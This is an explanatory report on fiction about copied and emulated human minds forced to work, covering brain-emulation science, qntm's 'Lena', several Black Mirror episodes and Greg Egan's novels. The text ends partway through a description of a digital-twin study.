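# Fiction about copied and emulated human minds used as tools or labor

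## What a copied mind is and what its owner can do with it

In "White Christmas", a 2014 special of the British television series *Black Mirror*, a woman named Greta pays for a household assistant that is a copy of her own mind and so knows exactly how she likes things. The copy wakes inside an egg-shaped device, believing she is Greta. A technician tells her that she is a copy and that her job is to run the house.

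In these stories, films, series and games, somebody copies a human mind, runs the copy on a machine or loads it into a new body, and makes it work without giving it a say. The original is the biological person, and the copy is a mind that comes from that person's brain or data and remembers being them. Frederik Pohl had most of the idea in "The Tunnel Under the World" in 1955. The best-known recent version is "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, the pen name of the British writer Sam Hughes.

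This report covers only fictional minds that someone copies in order to use them. It leaves out stories of digital afterlives, which are a separate tradition. Even in a grim example, Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), nobody wants work from the minds in the virtual hells. The report also leaves out robots and invented AIs with no human original. Some works are borderline cases. In another strand of "White Christmas", the police use a suspect's copy to get a confession, but then leave it running as a punishment rather than for any use. *Severance* has no copying, but an employer gets much the same hold over its staff by splitting their memories.

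| Year | Work | What the minds are for |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Frederik Pohl, "The Tunnel Under the World" (story) | Testing advertisements on a town that relives one day |
| 1994 | Greg Egan, *Permutation City* (novel) | A man's experiments on his own copies |
| 2002 | David Brin, *Kiln People* (novel) | Errands and jobs for short-lived clay doubles |
| 2003 | Vernor Vinge, "The Cookie Monster" (novella) | Office work by people who think it is their first day |
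| 2009 | *Moon* (film) | Lunar mining by clones who carry one man's memories |
| 2010 | Hannu Rajaniemi, *The Quantum Thief* (novel) | Any task at all, for enslaved uploads called gogols |
| 2014 | "White Christmas" (*Black Mirror*) | Running a household; extracting a confession |
| 2015 | *SOMA* (game) | Giving up a security code |
| 2017 | "USS Callister" (*Black Mirror*; sequel 2025) | Playing crew to a programmer in his private game |
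| 2021 | qntm, "Lena" (story) | General labor from a single man's scan |
| 2022 | *Severance* (series) | Office work by staff with no memory of life outside |
| 2022 | *Pantheon* (animated series) | Engineering work by uploaded employees |
| 2025 | *Mickey 17* (film) | Lethal jobs for a man whom a machine reprints after each death |

### Scan, model, run

Many of these plots rely on whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Such an emulation is also called an upload or, in the economist Robin Hanson's shorthand, an em.

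*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any method that works, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one.

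Building an emulation takes three steps. The scan comes first, and with present methods it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometers thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of pictures, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. (Fiction usually skips the destruction. Greta goes home afterwards, which the plot needs, since somebody has to enjoy the toast.)

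The next step is to turn the map into a model, with a rule for when each neuron fires and a strength for each connection. This is difficult because, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or slow each connection is, nor the neurons' electrical properties. Modelers guess the missing values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them. Recordings from the living brain would help, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

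Finally, a computer runs the model. It updates the whole network in tiny time steps, feeds in the signals that would have come from the eyes and skin, and reads out the signals that would have gone to the muscles.

Efforts to copy a brain have gone furthest with the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium released the complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. Six months earlier a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked to virtual food, stopped to clean off virtual dust, and ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its technical account, *How the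 Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more limited. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and separate controllers that had learned to mimic real flies directed the legs. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

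In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bing Wen Brunton and two colleagues connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the virtual body walked like a fly. Fly-like walking is therefore very weak evidence that a fly's brain is producing it, and anyone who wants to show a real emulation will need a better test than lifelike behavior.

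Work on mammals is less advanced. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers ran a model of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo. Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The researchers built the model from the Allen Institute's general databases of cell types and connections, according to GeekWire, so it doesn't reproduce the cortex or memories of any particular mouse, whereas a copied mind in fiction is a copy of a particular person. The largest volume of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimeter, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain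 simulation*, from May 2026, forecasts that simulating a complete fly or larval zebrafish is three to eight years away and that simulating a human being is probably a few decades away.

### Image, instance and fork

The stories begin once all this works and a mind can be stored as a file. Suppose an engineer scans a woman on Monday and saves the result. The saved file is called the **image**. If the engineer starts it on two machines, there are two running copies, or **instances**. Each remembers lying down in the scanner on Monday and knows nothing of the other. If one of them works until Friday and the engineer saves her again, the new file is a **fork**, which differs from the Monday image because it includes her experiences since then. Switching off an instance doesn't affect the image, so the engineer can start the image again next year or in fifty years, and the new instance will start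 out believing it is still Monday.

Mapping a brain for the first time would be enormously expensive, but copying the resulting model would cost almost nothing because it takes no new imaging or proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The finished model is much smaller than the pictures used to make it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw pictures of a mouse brain at about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and the memory for a running model with simplified neurons at one or two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between one and three petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes).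 This rough figure will be too low if a faithful emulation needs more biological detail, but it suggests why the owners in these stories copy minds so freely.

A perfect copy shares the original's past because the image contains it, so Greta and her copy both remember agreeing to the procedure. From the first second after that, they take in different things, and neither remembers what happens to the other. If the copy spends ten years running the heating and the calendar, Greta will have no memory of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy is still the same person, but the plots mostly don't depend on the answer.

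### Five powers

An ordinary employer can hire, instruct, watch, underpay and dismiss workers. Whoever runs a copied mind can do five more things, all of them routine software operations.

The operator can duplicate the worker, running as many instances of one image as there are machines for them. All the instances have the same skills and weak points, so whatever gets one working should get the others working too. Stories of mass labor, "Lena" above all, depend on this ability.

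Resetting means stopping an instance and starting again from an earlier saved state. The copy loses all memory of what happened after that state was saved, including anything it had learned about its own situation. Stories in which copies repeat the same first day endlessly depend on resetting, and the two classic cases are Pohl's town and Vinge's office staff.

A copy's speed depends on its hardware. The speed-up is the ratio of the time the copy experiences to the time that passes outside. For the mouse cortex on Fugaku it was about 1/32, so six months of computing would have given the model less than six days of activity. Writers nearly always make the copy run faster than the outside world instead. When Greta's copy refuses to work, the technician makes her sit through six months in a few seconds of his own time. Stories about breaking a copy's resistance tend to depend on this power.

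The operator also controls everything the copy perceives. In Eon's fly, a program converts events in a virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons, updating every 15 milliseconds. The dust that the fly stopped to clean off was only that activity. A human emulation would perceive daylight, the taste of coffee, or a colleague's face in the same way. It could check one perception only against another, and the operator would supply both. Stories of deception, in which the copy does not know what it is, depend on this control.

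Deletion is the simplest of the owner's powers. A deleted instance cannot sue or talk to a newspaper, as a dismissed employee might. This power is central to stories about disposable workers, including some in which computers are not central. The men in *Moon* and *Mickey 17* have bodies, but their employers treat those bodies like files that can be deleted, since another with the same memories is always available.

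These powers are worse in combination. An employer gets one chance to persuade an employee, who remembers the conversation, but an operator can try one script, reset the copy, and try another in a different room with a different face on the screen, using a thousand instances at once until something works. The copy who finally agrees believes she has heard the request only once. In *SOMA*, the player does something similar, restarting a dead man's copy in one staged setting after another until he gives up a security code.

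These powers also interfere with each other, and much of the plotting comes from that. A reset removes a worker's grievance, but also whatever the worker learned on the job. A threat of deletion is useless against a copy who will have forgotten it by morning. Six months alone in an empty room may make a mind obedient or leave it unfit for anything, so an operator who uses speed to coerce a copy needs to keep the saved image safe.

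### The assumption that the copy is conscious

These operations harm the copy only if it has experiences. Nearly all the writers assume that it does, and few argue for it. They hardly need to, because readers who follow a copy's thoughts and fears accept that it has experiences before they think to question it.

It is still an assumption that an emulation is conscious. The technical definition of an emulation concerns causes and behavior, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness out of their survey. But the definition gives the assumption some support, because when an emulation says it is frightened, its words have the same kind of causes as they would have had in the original person, unlike the words of a program that has only learned how frightened people write. I think many readers find that persuasive without putting it into words.

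Someone who believes that experience depends on living tissue can accept all of this and still deny that the copy feels anything, and no current experiment could settle the question. A small version of it has already come up. After the male fly's wiring was released in September 2026, hobbyists connected it to video games, and a Reddit user worried that they were torturing the fly. Mineault answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not even run a full loop from sensation to movement. That answer fits crude models with guessed parameters, but it does not carry over to the emulation of a whole person that the stories stipulate. If such an emulation also feels nothing, it has lost nothing, and any wrong in the stories is done to the original, whose memories and skills someone else now owns.

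## "Lena": how one brain scan is put to work

"Lena" is written as a Wikipedia article from the mid-2070s, with no scenes or dialogue. Its subject is a computer file called MMAcevedo, short for Mnemonic Map/Acevedo. The file is a brain scan of Miguel Acevedo Álvarez, a neurology graduate, and was the first human scan to run on a computer without quickly crashing. By the time of the article, people have been running it for more than forty years, and much of the text is practical advice about getting work out of it.

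qntm wrote the first draft in November 2020 and put the story on his website on January 4, 2021. He collected it in *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* in November 2022, and Author Wars' *Lena*, a page of publication records, also lists it in *The Big Book of Cyberpunk* (2023), an anthology of more than 1,100 pages. The name in the title appears nowhere in the text. It alludes to a photograph that engineers used for decades to test image-processing software.

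qntm did not mean "Lena" as a forecast. He told Uri Bram in *QNTM on memes, anti-memes, and knowledge that doesn't want to be shared* that 2031 was the earliest credible year for the scan, and that he thought it extremely unlikely that simulating a brain would ever cost less than hiring a person or writing an ordinary program. He believed that simulating one neuron takes a supercomputer, which is too pessimistic, at least for simplified neurons, as the simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku shows. But he called the employer's wish to get the work done without having to think about the people doing it realistic.

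### From a guarded file to a free one

Researchers at the University of New Mexico scan Acevedo on August 1, 2031. He is about 21, knows the field, and agrees freely to the scan. He survives the procedure, which he would not with any present method. The file takes up 974.3 pebibytes, a little over an exabyte. Engineers in the 2070s compress it without loss to 6.75 tebibytes, small enough for a handful of ordinary drives. That is about 86 bytes per neuron, well over a hundred times less than Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a running model. Either the engineers have found a great deal of redundancy in the human brain, or qntm wanted a file that people could easily share. Smaller versions, under a tebibyte, leave out most or all of Acevedo's memories.

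The researchers first run the scan on August 10, at 8.3 percent of normal human speed. The copy reports extreme discomfort, caused by a fault in his simulated sense of touch, and asks them to stop. They end the run after seven and a quarter minutes of simulated time, or nearly an hour and a half of real time. This is one of very few requests from a copy that anyone in the article grants. Later that month the copy and the original appear together at a press conference, and at the end of the year *Time* magazine names them both Persons of the Year.

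For eighteen years Acevedo keeps some control. Other laboratories receive more than 80 duplicates, each with his permission or, from 2043, with the permission of an organization he set up to manage the rights. Demand falls in the mid-2040s because researchers can get other scans, from people who set fewer conditions or who were scanned against their will. qntm mentions the involuntary scans only once, in half a sentence. In 2049 it becomes known that people are sharing and running MMAcevedo without permission. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts rule in a series of decisions that he has no right to control how anyone uses his brain image.

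The article does not include the judges' reasoning. Because their decision makes the scan free, it becomes the most widely copied in the world, though laboratories had been using it less and less. Acevedo comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. He dies of heart failure in 2073. The account of the legal dispute concerns only his permission, and no court seems to have considered whether anyone should ask the copies for theirs.

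On GreaterWrong, a reader asked whether ordinary people in the story's future think all this is acceptable. Someone compared it to factory farming, which continues despite many people's objections. Another reader doubted the comparison, because people find it much harder to explain away the suffering of humans than that of animals. The reply was that slaveholders had explained away human suffering, and that doing so would be even easier with a mind that has no body, since one could always claim that it only copies the appearance of suffering. History supports that reply. In the story, human rights groups oppose the scan from the beginning and several countries have outlawed the use of MMAcevedo, but millions of instances are running anyway.

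### The right lie for a willing worker

Most uploads in the story wake up disoriented and then panic, because the people scanned later knew what happens to scans. Acevedo was scanned before the industry existed and had not read the sort of fiction that might have warned him, so his copy wakes up excited and friendly. The copy wants to know how much time has passed and which experiment he is in, and can guess at the likely ones. He also asks about the original Acevedo and wants to talk to him.

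MMAcevedo is valuable because he doesn't need a cooperation protocol, the story's term for the routine that makes a newly started upload willing to work. Operators have to run this protocol on other uploads, and even at high speed it uses computing time. The share of computing time left for the assigned work is called the duty cycle. MMAcevedo's is typically 99.4 percent, which hardly any other upload can match.

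Operators do need to lie to him about the date. Starting in the mid-2030s, they tried various dates and found that he works best if he believes it is the second quarter of 2033, when the research would be young and busy and he is glad to be part of it. If they tell him it is 2031 or 2032, he notices that his virtual surroundings are too good for that year's technology and grows suspicious. Any year from the 2040s on makes him ask complicated questions about politics and society, and a date after 2100 alarms him or makes him doubt everything else he hears.

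qntm's phrase for the search that produced this date is "iterative experimentation". In practice somebody started a man, told him a year, watched him become suspicious or frightened, and switched him off, and then did it again with another year. The copies who saw through the story could not warn the next one.

Operators also have to explain the original's absence. They tell the copy that the research is going so well that Acevedo is overworked and has had to miss a session for the first time. For a few jobs they have to admit the real year, and then they supply a short, largely invented history of the world in which the original is alive and enjoying a productive retirement. Telling the copy the truth causes "dismay, withdrawal, and a reluctance to cooperate", which the operators treat as a software fault.

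### How an instance wears out, and how the image does

MMAcevedo is hesitant about menial work, such as analyzing pictures, driving vehicles or controlling drones in warehouses and kitchens, but he does as he is told. He is very good at it at first. The quality drops within 200 to 300 subjective hours (hours as he experiences them), and within another 100 he is in open revolt. These figures assume that he works a third of the time and rests for the remainder. A copy therefore lasts about two weeks, subjectively. That is three or four hours of real time if the job lets him run at a hundred times normal speed, but a copy driving a truck has to run at normal speed.

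qntm doesn't describe a revolt or how the operator responds to one. Presumably the operator deletes the instance and starts another, which wakes up cheerful in 2033. Newer images, made for this kind of work, spend at least half their time working and "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours". MMAcevedo also wants more virtual comforts than they do, which the article attributes to his privileged background.

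Even with careful treatment, an instance develops dementia at 59, about 38 subjective years after the scan. Heavier work brings on more serious mental illness in a year or two. In experiments, one instance reached a subjective age of 145 before his simulated brain died. Somebody must have kept him running for about 124 subjective years to find out how long he would last. At a hundredfold speed-up, this would have taken about fifteen months.

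A restart undoes all of this, but it cannot fix the problems of the saved image itself. One is context drift, the loss of usefulness as the world changes and the image's knowledge does not. MMAcevedo is better suited to analysis, criticism and writing reports than to driving trucks, but his performance at these has been falling since the early 2060s because he knows nothing that happened after August 2031. He does not understand even the industry he works in. By 2075 his English and Spanish are slightly old-fashioned, and operators often have to reword their instructions and expect that one day he will be able to follow only pictures. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (2023) raises the possibility that people will someday have to talk to today's frozen chatbots in language they find archaic.

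Teaching him doesn't help much. Operators have trained forks of MMAcevedo in nearly every living language and some dead ones, but the training takes subjective years and usually leaves the forks exhausted or rebellious.

By 2050 the people who use him have also judged his creativity "entirely exhausted". The phrase must refer to the image, because any single instance could rest or start over. Every new instance has the same memories, tastes and habits of thought, so after enough of them have given their ideas, another would presumably have little to add.

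According to the article, some people regard MMAcevedo as the first immortal, and a copy of him is travelling beyond the solar system aboard a space probe. Readers on Hacker News argued in December 2023 about whether anyone should envy him. One thought that living forever would almost make his fate worth accepting. Another answered that an instance lives for a few hours among people who are alien to him and then dies, and that repeating this infinitely is not living forever. A third pointed to the advantages of having a saved self, such as escaping an illness or starting a company whose twelve employees are all you. The company idea appeals to me, but it depends on the twelve employees owning the company, and in "Lena" the owner is always someone else.

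### What the jargon leaves out

The standard ways of making an ordinary upload cooperate are red-washing, blue-washing and the Objective Statement Protocols. qntm names them once, to say that MMAcevedo doesn't need them, and never describes them.

The obvious guess is that red-washing floods the whole mind with pain or fear, and blue-washing floods it with pleasure or calm. The story gives a little evidence for the guess about red. MMAcevedo also responds, though poorly, to "red motivation", which is mentioned right after his revolts and demands for comfort, where a reader would expect to find punishment. The evidence for blue is weaker. The name "Objective Statement Protocols" could refer to reciting objective facts to the upload (that it is a copy, what year it is, that nobody is coming) or to stating the objective it has to meet.

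Readers have drawn on their own experience to fill in what the story leaves unsaid. In a February 2026 discussion on Hacker News, TophWells took the bland terms as a cover for the worst kinds of torture. Another reader, who had been learning to write prompts for language models, said that finding a series of inputs that coerces a black box into performing for a while reminded them of the story. The text allows both interpretations, one of agony and the other of clever wording.

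The encyclopedia form makes omissions like this believable, because real reference articles are full of terms that readers are expected to know or look up. qntm also mentions a KES case, a Whitney case and some Seafront Experiments in passing, as disasters so famous in the 2070s that they need no explanation, but there are no articles about them to look up. One Hacker News reader in 2023 found the story most effective in a version laid out like a real Wikipedia page.

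The form also mostly leaves out the operators and companies who do these things. Wherever somebody lies to the copy, qntm uses the passive voice, so the liar is never identified. The story calls the copy "he" when he wakes up and asks his questions, but "it" when the subject is how to get him to work. A note at the top directs readers looking for the human being to a different article.

Above all, the article is written for someone who wants to use the file. Anyone who follows its advice about dates with interest, and starts to see why 2033 would work better than 2032, has begun to think like an operator. The precise figures add to this effect because they sound responsible. Yet people could only have obtained a figure such as 200 to 300 hours by running a great many copies until they broke down and keeping records.

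Readers differ on whether they notice the jokes or the horror in "Lena" first, since both come from the same sentences. A reader on Bookclubs' page for *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* compared the style to an engineering journal and enjoyed it as a "mirthful jab at the tech industry". Call to Reason's review of the collection calls "Lena" an article rather than a story, and finds it grim and ugly but exactly what one would expect to happen. On GreaterWrong, the first response was "Subtle?" when someone posted it with a warning about subtle horror.

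### Adding up 152 billion years

qntm gives enough numbers for a reader to check them against each other. In total, copies of MMAcevedo have lived more than 152 billion subjective years, or about ten times as many if one includes illicit, modified copies. Between 6.5 and 10 million instances are running at any given moment. And towards the end of Acevedo's life it became possible to run millions of uploads at a hundredfold speed-up.

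Suppose that all the present instances run at that speed. Each then lives 100 subjective years per calendar year, and together they live:

- at the low estimate, 6.5 million × 100 = 650 million subjective years a year;
- at the high estimate, 10 million × 100 = 1 billion subjective years a year.

At these rates it would take between 152 and 234 years to reach 152 billion. The latest year mentioned in the article is 2075, only 44 years after the scan, so past use must have been heavier. How much heavier depends on when most of it took place.

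| Period in which the copies lived their 152 billion years | Subjective years per calendar year | Average number of instances at hundredfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2031–2075, since the scan | 3.5 billion | 35 million |
| 2049–2075, since unauthorized copying came to light | 5.8 billion | 58 million |
| 2065–2075, if the fast hardware arrived around 2065 | 15.2 billion | 152 million |

Even the assumptions in the first row require at least three times as many instances as are running now. They are also the least plausible, since for eighteen years there were only some 80 authorized duplicates and the earliest hardware ran slower than real time. The assumptions in the last row require fifteen to twenty-three times as many instances as are running now. All three estimates are probably too low, because the copies who drive vehicles and operate kitchen drones can't run at a hundred times normal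 speed.

A large peak in use followed by a decline would fit the remark that industry now considers MMAcevedo obsolete. But the image's work had already started to get worse in the early 2060s, and the fast hardware came late in Acevedo's life, so the heaviest use would have come when better images were available. Perhaps users still chose MMAcevedo because it was free. A thousandfold speed-up would also reconcile the figures, since the present instances would then need only 15 to 23 years, but the article contains no hint of one. Or qntm may have picked a few large numbers without multiplying them. That wouldn't hurt an imitation of Wikipedia, since real articles often take two estimates from different sources.

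The eight billion people now alive would take 19 years to live a combined 152 billion years. If every instance had lasted 400 hours, which is about when those doing menial work start to revolt, there would have been about 3.3 trillion of them, each a young man waking up and asking how the research is going. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because some instances ran for decades and others for minutes.

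### Why not save a willing copy?

Operators run the cooperation protocol every time they start an upload, although they could run it once, save the willing mind as a fork, and start every later instance from there. TophWells raised this on Hacker News and concluded that the technology doesn't make sense because it exists only to serve the story, which is a parable about slavery and labor rights rather than a prediction.

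That may well be right, but the operators have something of an excuse. Saving an upload's progress also saves any damage, as the worn-out language forks show. An upload saved after red-washing would wake up remembering it, and might have fewer useful hours. The best way to win an upload over may also depend on the job, as it does with MMAcevedo, who is told a different story when the work requires the true date.

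I don't think the excuse does much to answer the engineering objection. An hour or a week of coercion should cause much less wear than years of language lessons, and an operator could keep one fork for each type of job. An industry that measures duty cycles to a tenth of a percent would certainly have tried that approach.

Saving a fork after the coercion would change the story less than one might expect. The coercion would happen once instead of at every start, which would reduce suffering if the protocol is as bad as it sounds. But every instance would remember going through it and could not tell that it had happened to an earlier run. The workers would still wear out, and operators would still delete them.

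MMAcevedo is already very close to what the objectors propose. He was rested, curious and eager to help when he was scanned on August 1, 2031, and operators have started from that saved state ever since. He already gives them a duty cycle of 99.4 percent, so a better saved state could add at most 0.6 percentage points.

### "Driver" and "Masterpiece"

qntm returned to this world in "Driver", which appears in the same collection. It is another dry article about another scanned person, whose image operators use to manage other images. Oleksandr Zholud, reviewing the book on Goodreads' *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* page, quotes a passage about the condition that these other workers get into. Some are bored or confused, some are in "non-functional protest states", and others are caught in "permanent blue/red condition loops".

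That last phrase is a small clue that red and blue are conditions that operators put a mind into, and that a mind can fail to come out of them. "Driver" also adds a way of dealing with a revolt other than starting again, which "Lena" lacks. The overseer is a copied person too, so the owner no longer has to face the workers even through a screen. The title can mean a piece of software that controls a device or, in an older sense, the man who stood over slaves in the field. Zholud gave "Driver" full marks, while another reviewer on Goodreads saw little substance or purpose in it after "Lena".

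Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, published his own sequel, "Masterpiece", in February 2024. It is written as a cheerful announcement for the fourth annual contest in "mindscaping", the art of altering a mind. Contestants all start from the same MMAcevedo scan and change it into something else, and this year's theme is the weird and wonderful.

Ngo's artists edit Acevedo's mind directly, and nobody in their contest needs him to do work such as driving a truck or writing a report. In "Lena", most operators leave his personality as it is and work around it, for example by giving him a false date or a few comforts. Even the five powers described earlier leave the mind as the scanner recorded it. An operator who can edit the mind doesn't need to deceive Acevedo, because he can remove whatever in him would have objected to the truth. The contestants also don't need anyone's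 permission to use his scan, since the courts in "Lena" have already settled that.

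## Copies made from harvested personal data

Miguel Acevedo agreed to his scan, but in several stories, most of them episodes of *Black Mirror*, the original is never scanned and doesn't know that a copy exists. Someone makes the copy from a used coffee cup or the recordings on a phone.

### A coffee cup and a lollipop

In "USS Callister" (2017), Robert Daly is the co-founder and chief programmer of a company that makes Infinity, an online virtual reality game. His colleagues treat him badly. At home he plays a private version of the game, altered to look like his favorite old television series, *Space Fleet*, and crews his starship with copies of his colleagues made from their DNA. When a new programmer, Nanette Cole, joins, Daly takes a cup she has thrown away, and a copy of her wakes up on the ship as Lieutenant Cole, with the original's memories.

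The crew's job is to admire him. They follow his orders, lose every argument and cheer each victory, after which he kisses the women. They can stop acting once he logs off. Charlie Brooker, who wrote the episode with William Bridges, compared them to the toys in *Toy Story*, which have to keep still until the boy leaves the room.

Daly completely controls their bodies. When Nanette refuses an order, he removes her face, leaving her without a mouth or nose, and she suffocates without dying until she gives in. He turns another woman into a monster for defending her. A colleague he has cast as the villain begs for death, but Daly refuses because the *Space Fleet* code forbids killing.

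Daly's business partner, James Walton, obeys for another reason. Daly once used a lollipop to make a copy of Walton's young son, killed the boy in front of his father, and kept the lollipop. If Walton's copy died, Daly could copy both father and son again the same evening, and neither new copy would remember what had happened. Most of the crew would accept death as an escape, but Daly could remake them too unless someone stole the samples.

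Nanette first sends her original a message disguised as an invitation to the game. The original asks Daly about it, and he tells her it is spam. The copies then take over the device Daly uses to control the game, open the original's private photographs, and blackmail her into robbing his apartment while he answers the door to a pizza delivery. The blackmail works because the copy knows what would frighten the original. The crew fly into a wormhole that leads to the game's next update, expecting it to delete them, but they emerge alive in the public version of Infinity. Daly is trapped in his private version and dies in his chair.

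### The programmer at the center of the game

"USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025) begins three months later. The copies have no player accounts, so they rob players to survive. Players can reconnect after being shot, but the copies die. The players take the copies for cheats and complain on the game's forums.

The crew need a private server to be safe, and to get one they have to reach the game's source code. At the center of the game they find another copy of Daly. The real Walton made him with the same illegal DNA device and left him there alone to build new planets for Infinity indefinitely. He does work that game developers often leave to procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds landscapes from rules.

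The original Daly copied people for his own amusement and made no money from it. Walton sells a game, and all of its new worlds are made by one unpaid worker, a copy of Daly. This gives the copy some leverage, which is rare in these stories. He has set up a dead man's switch that will delete the game if he dies.

By this point the original Nanette is in a coma after being hit by a car. Daly's copy offers to put the copied Nanette's mind into the original's body through a brain implant, and he starts to copy and paste her. Nanette realizes that this would leave a second Nanette behind to keep him company, and she demands that he cut and paste instead. Moving a file between computers normally means copying it and then deleting the first version, but the episode doesn't address this. He attacks her, and she kills him. She wakes up in the hospital with the rest of the crew inside her head, watching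 through her eyes. The FBI eventually arrests Walton.

### Agreeing to the terms and conditions

In "Joan Is Awful" (2023), Joan Tait fires a colleague, complains about her fiancé to her therapist and kisses an ex-boyfriend. That evening she finds all of it in a new drama on Streamberry, a streaming service that looks just like Netflix, with Salma Hayek as Joan. Her fiancé leaves and her employer fires her. A lawyer explains that she agreed to all this in Streamberry's terms and conditions, so the company doesn't have to steal anything. It collects what her devices pick up, and a quantum computer turns it into drama with computer-generated actors. Hayek licensed her likeness instead of acting in the show, and her own lawyer tells her that the license covers whatever her version of Joan does.

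Streamberry's chief executive chose Joan because she is completely average, and plans a similar series about every subscriber. All the shows will be unflattering because that keeps people watching.

Joan can't withdraw her data, so she makes it embarrassing to use. She defecates in a church during a wedding, knowing that Hayek's likeness will have to do the same on screen. Hayek comes to find her, and they set out to destroy the computer. When they reach it, a technician tells them that they are inside a drama themselves. There are at least four Joans:

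- Source Joan, the real woman whose devices supply the data;
- the Joan whom the audience has been following, who has the licensed face of the actress Annie Murphy;
- Hayek's Joan, in the series that this second Joan watches;
- a further Joan with Cate Blanchett's face, in the series that Hayek's Joan watches.

Only Source Joan accepted any terms, and whether her acceptance could bind the others is discussed later. Source Joan has already done everything the second Joan does, including smashing the computer. The chief executive begs her not to, because the simulated worlds will end with it, but she does it anyway. If the people in those worlds have experiences, this is a mass killing, but the episode treats it as a happy ending, with Source Joan under house arrest and running a coffee shop.

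### Copies for a dating app, a doll and a child

A copy can be useful because it resists. In "Hang the DJ" (2017), Amy and Frank live in a closed community where a device assigns them to partners for fixed periods. They fall in love, notice that neither remembers anything from before the system, and climb the wall. They are one of a thousand simulated pairs, 998 of which rebelled, so a dating app tells the real Amy and Frank, who have never met, that they are a 99.8 percent match. Brooker has said that reality ends for the couples who didn't rebel. He first thought of running a thousand copies when someone asked whether the simulated confession in "White Christmas" would stand up as evidence, and he answered that the police could repeat it in slightly different settings. The episode doesn't explain how the app gets its copies, though its users presumably filled in a profile.

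"Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" (2019) concerns a pop singer, Ashley O, and a talking doll with her encouraging public personality. The doll contains a copy of her whole mind, but a software limiter suppresses most of it. The singer's aunt, who is also her manager, drugs her into a coma and extracts new songs from her brain activity. A teenage fan's sister uses her father's mousetrap software to remove the limiter, and the doll, now very foul-mouthed, leads a rescue of the singer. The makers copied far more of Ashley's mind than the toy needed, and a simpler model would have been safer.

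In Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), Nasim, a computer scientist in Tehran, takes public brain maps from thousands of dead donors and adjusts them using scans of a living person looking at pictures or recalling memories. Her first success is a copy of a footballer's motor skills, which lets fans play against him in virtual reality. Then Martin, a widower dying of cancer, asks her for a virtual father for his young son. Martin tests the result by posing as the boy, and it overreacts to him. The copy can do little on its own behalf, so the resistance comes from a human rights group that opposes making conscious software with no control over its own life. After Martin's death, Nasim comes to agree and regards what she made as an "abridged, mutilated person".

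In an earlier Egan story, "A Kidnapping" (1995), hackers demand a ransom from a man for a copy of his wife. She is safe and has never been scanned, but he has, and the hackers reconstructed her from his memories. His wife tears up a self-portrait to show him that harming an image of her doesn't hurt her, but he still pays the ransom.

### What a cup can hold

An early draft of "USS Callister" explained the copies' memories by giving every character a Grain, an implant from an older episode that records everything its wearer sees and hears. Brooker cut the Grain because he decided that including recordings as well as DNA was too much detail. In the finished episode, one of the crew dismisses the question of where the memories come from by calling Daly's machine a gizmo.

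The draft made more sense than copying a mind from DNA. A human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is less than a millionth of the earlier estimate for a running model of a human brain. DNA also doesn't record memories. Even with a perfect machine, Daly could only have grown a baby who looked like Nanette, because nothing she learned at school or said to her mother changed the sequence of her DNA. Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA, and they don't share memories.

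Recordings would give him much more, including her voice, opinions, habits and friends, and whatever she had said about her past. But a copy built from them would be a simulation rather than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary. It would have to make up anything she noticed but never mentioned, and its words would not have the same kind of causes as hers, which weakens the case that it feels anything. Nasim's method in *Zendegi* falls between simulation and emulation, because brain imaging gives her a little evidence of what happens inside the brain.

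### How well do simulated individuals work?

Researchers now build simulations of particular people from recorded data and usually call them digital twins. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) set off much of the current interest. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society for about two hours each. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They then asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and compared its answers with the participant's own. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the participants answered all the questions again two weeks later.

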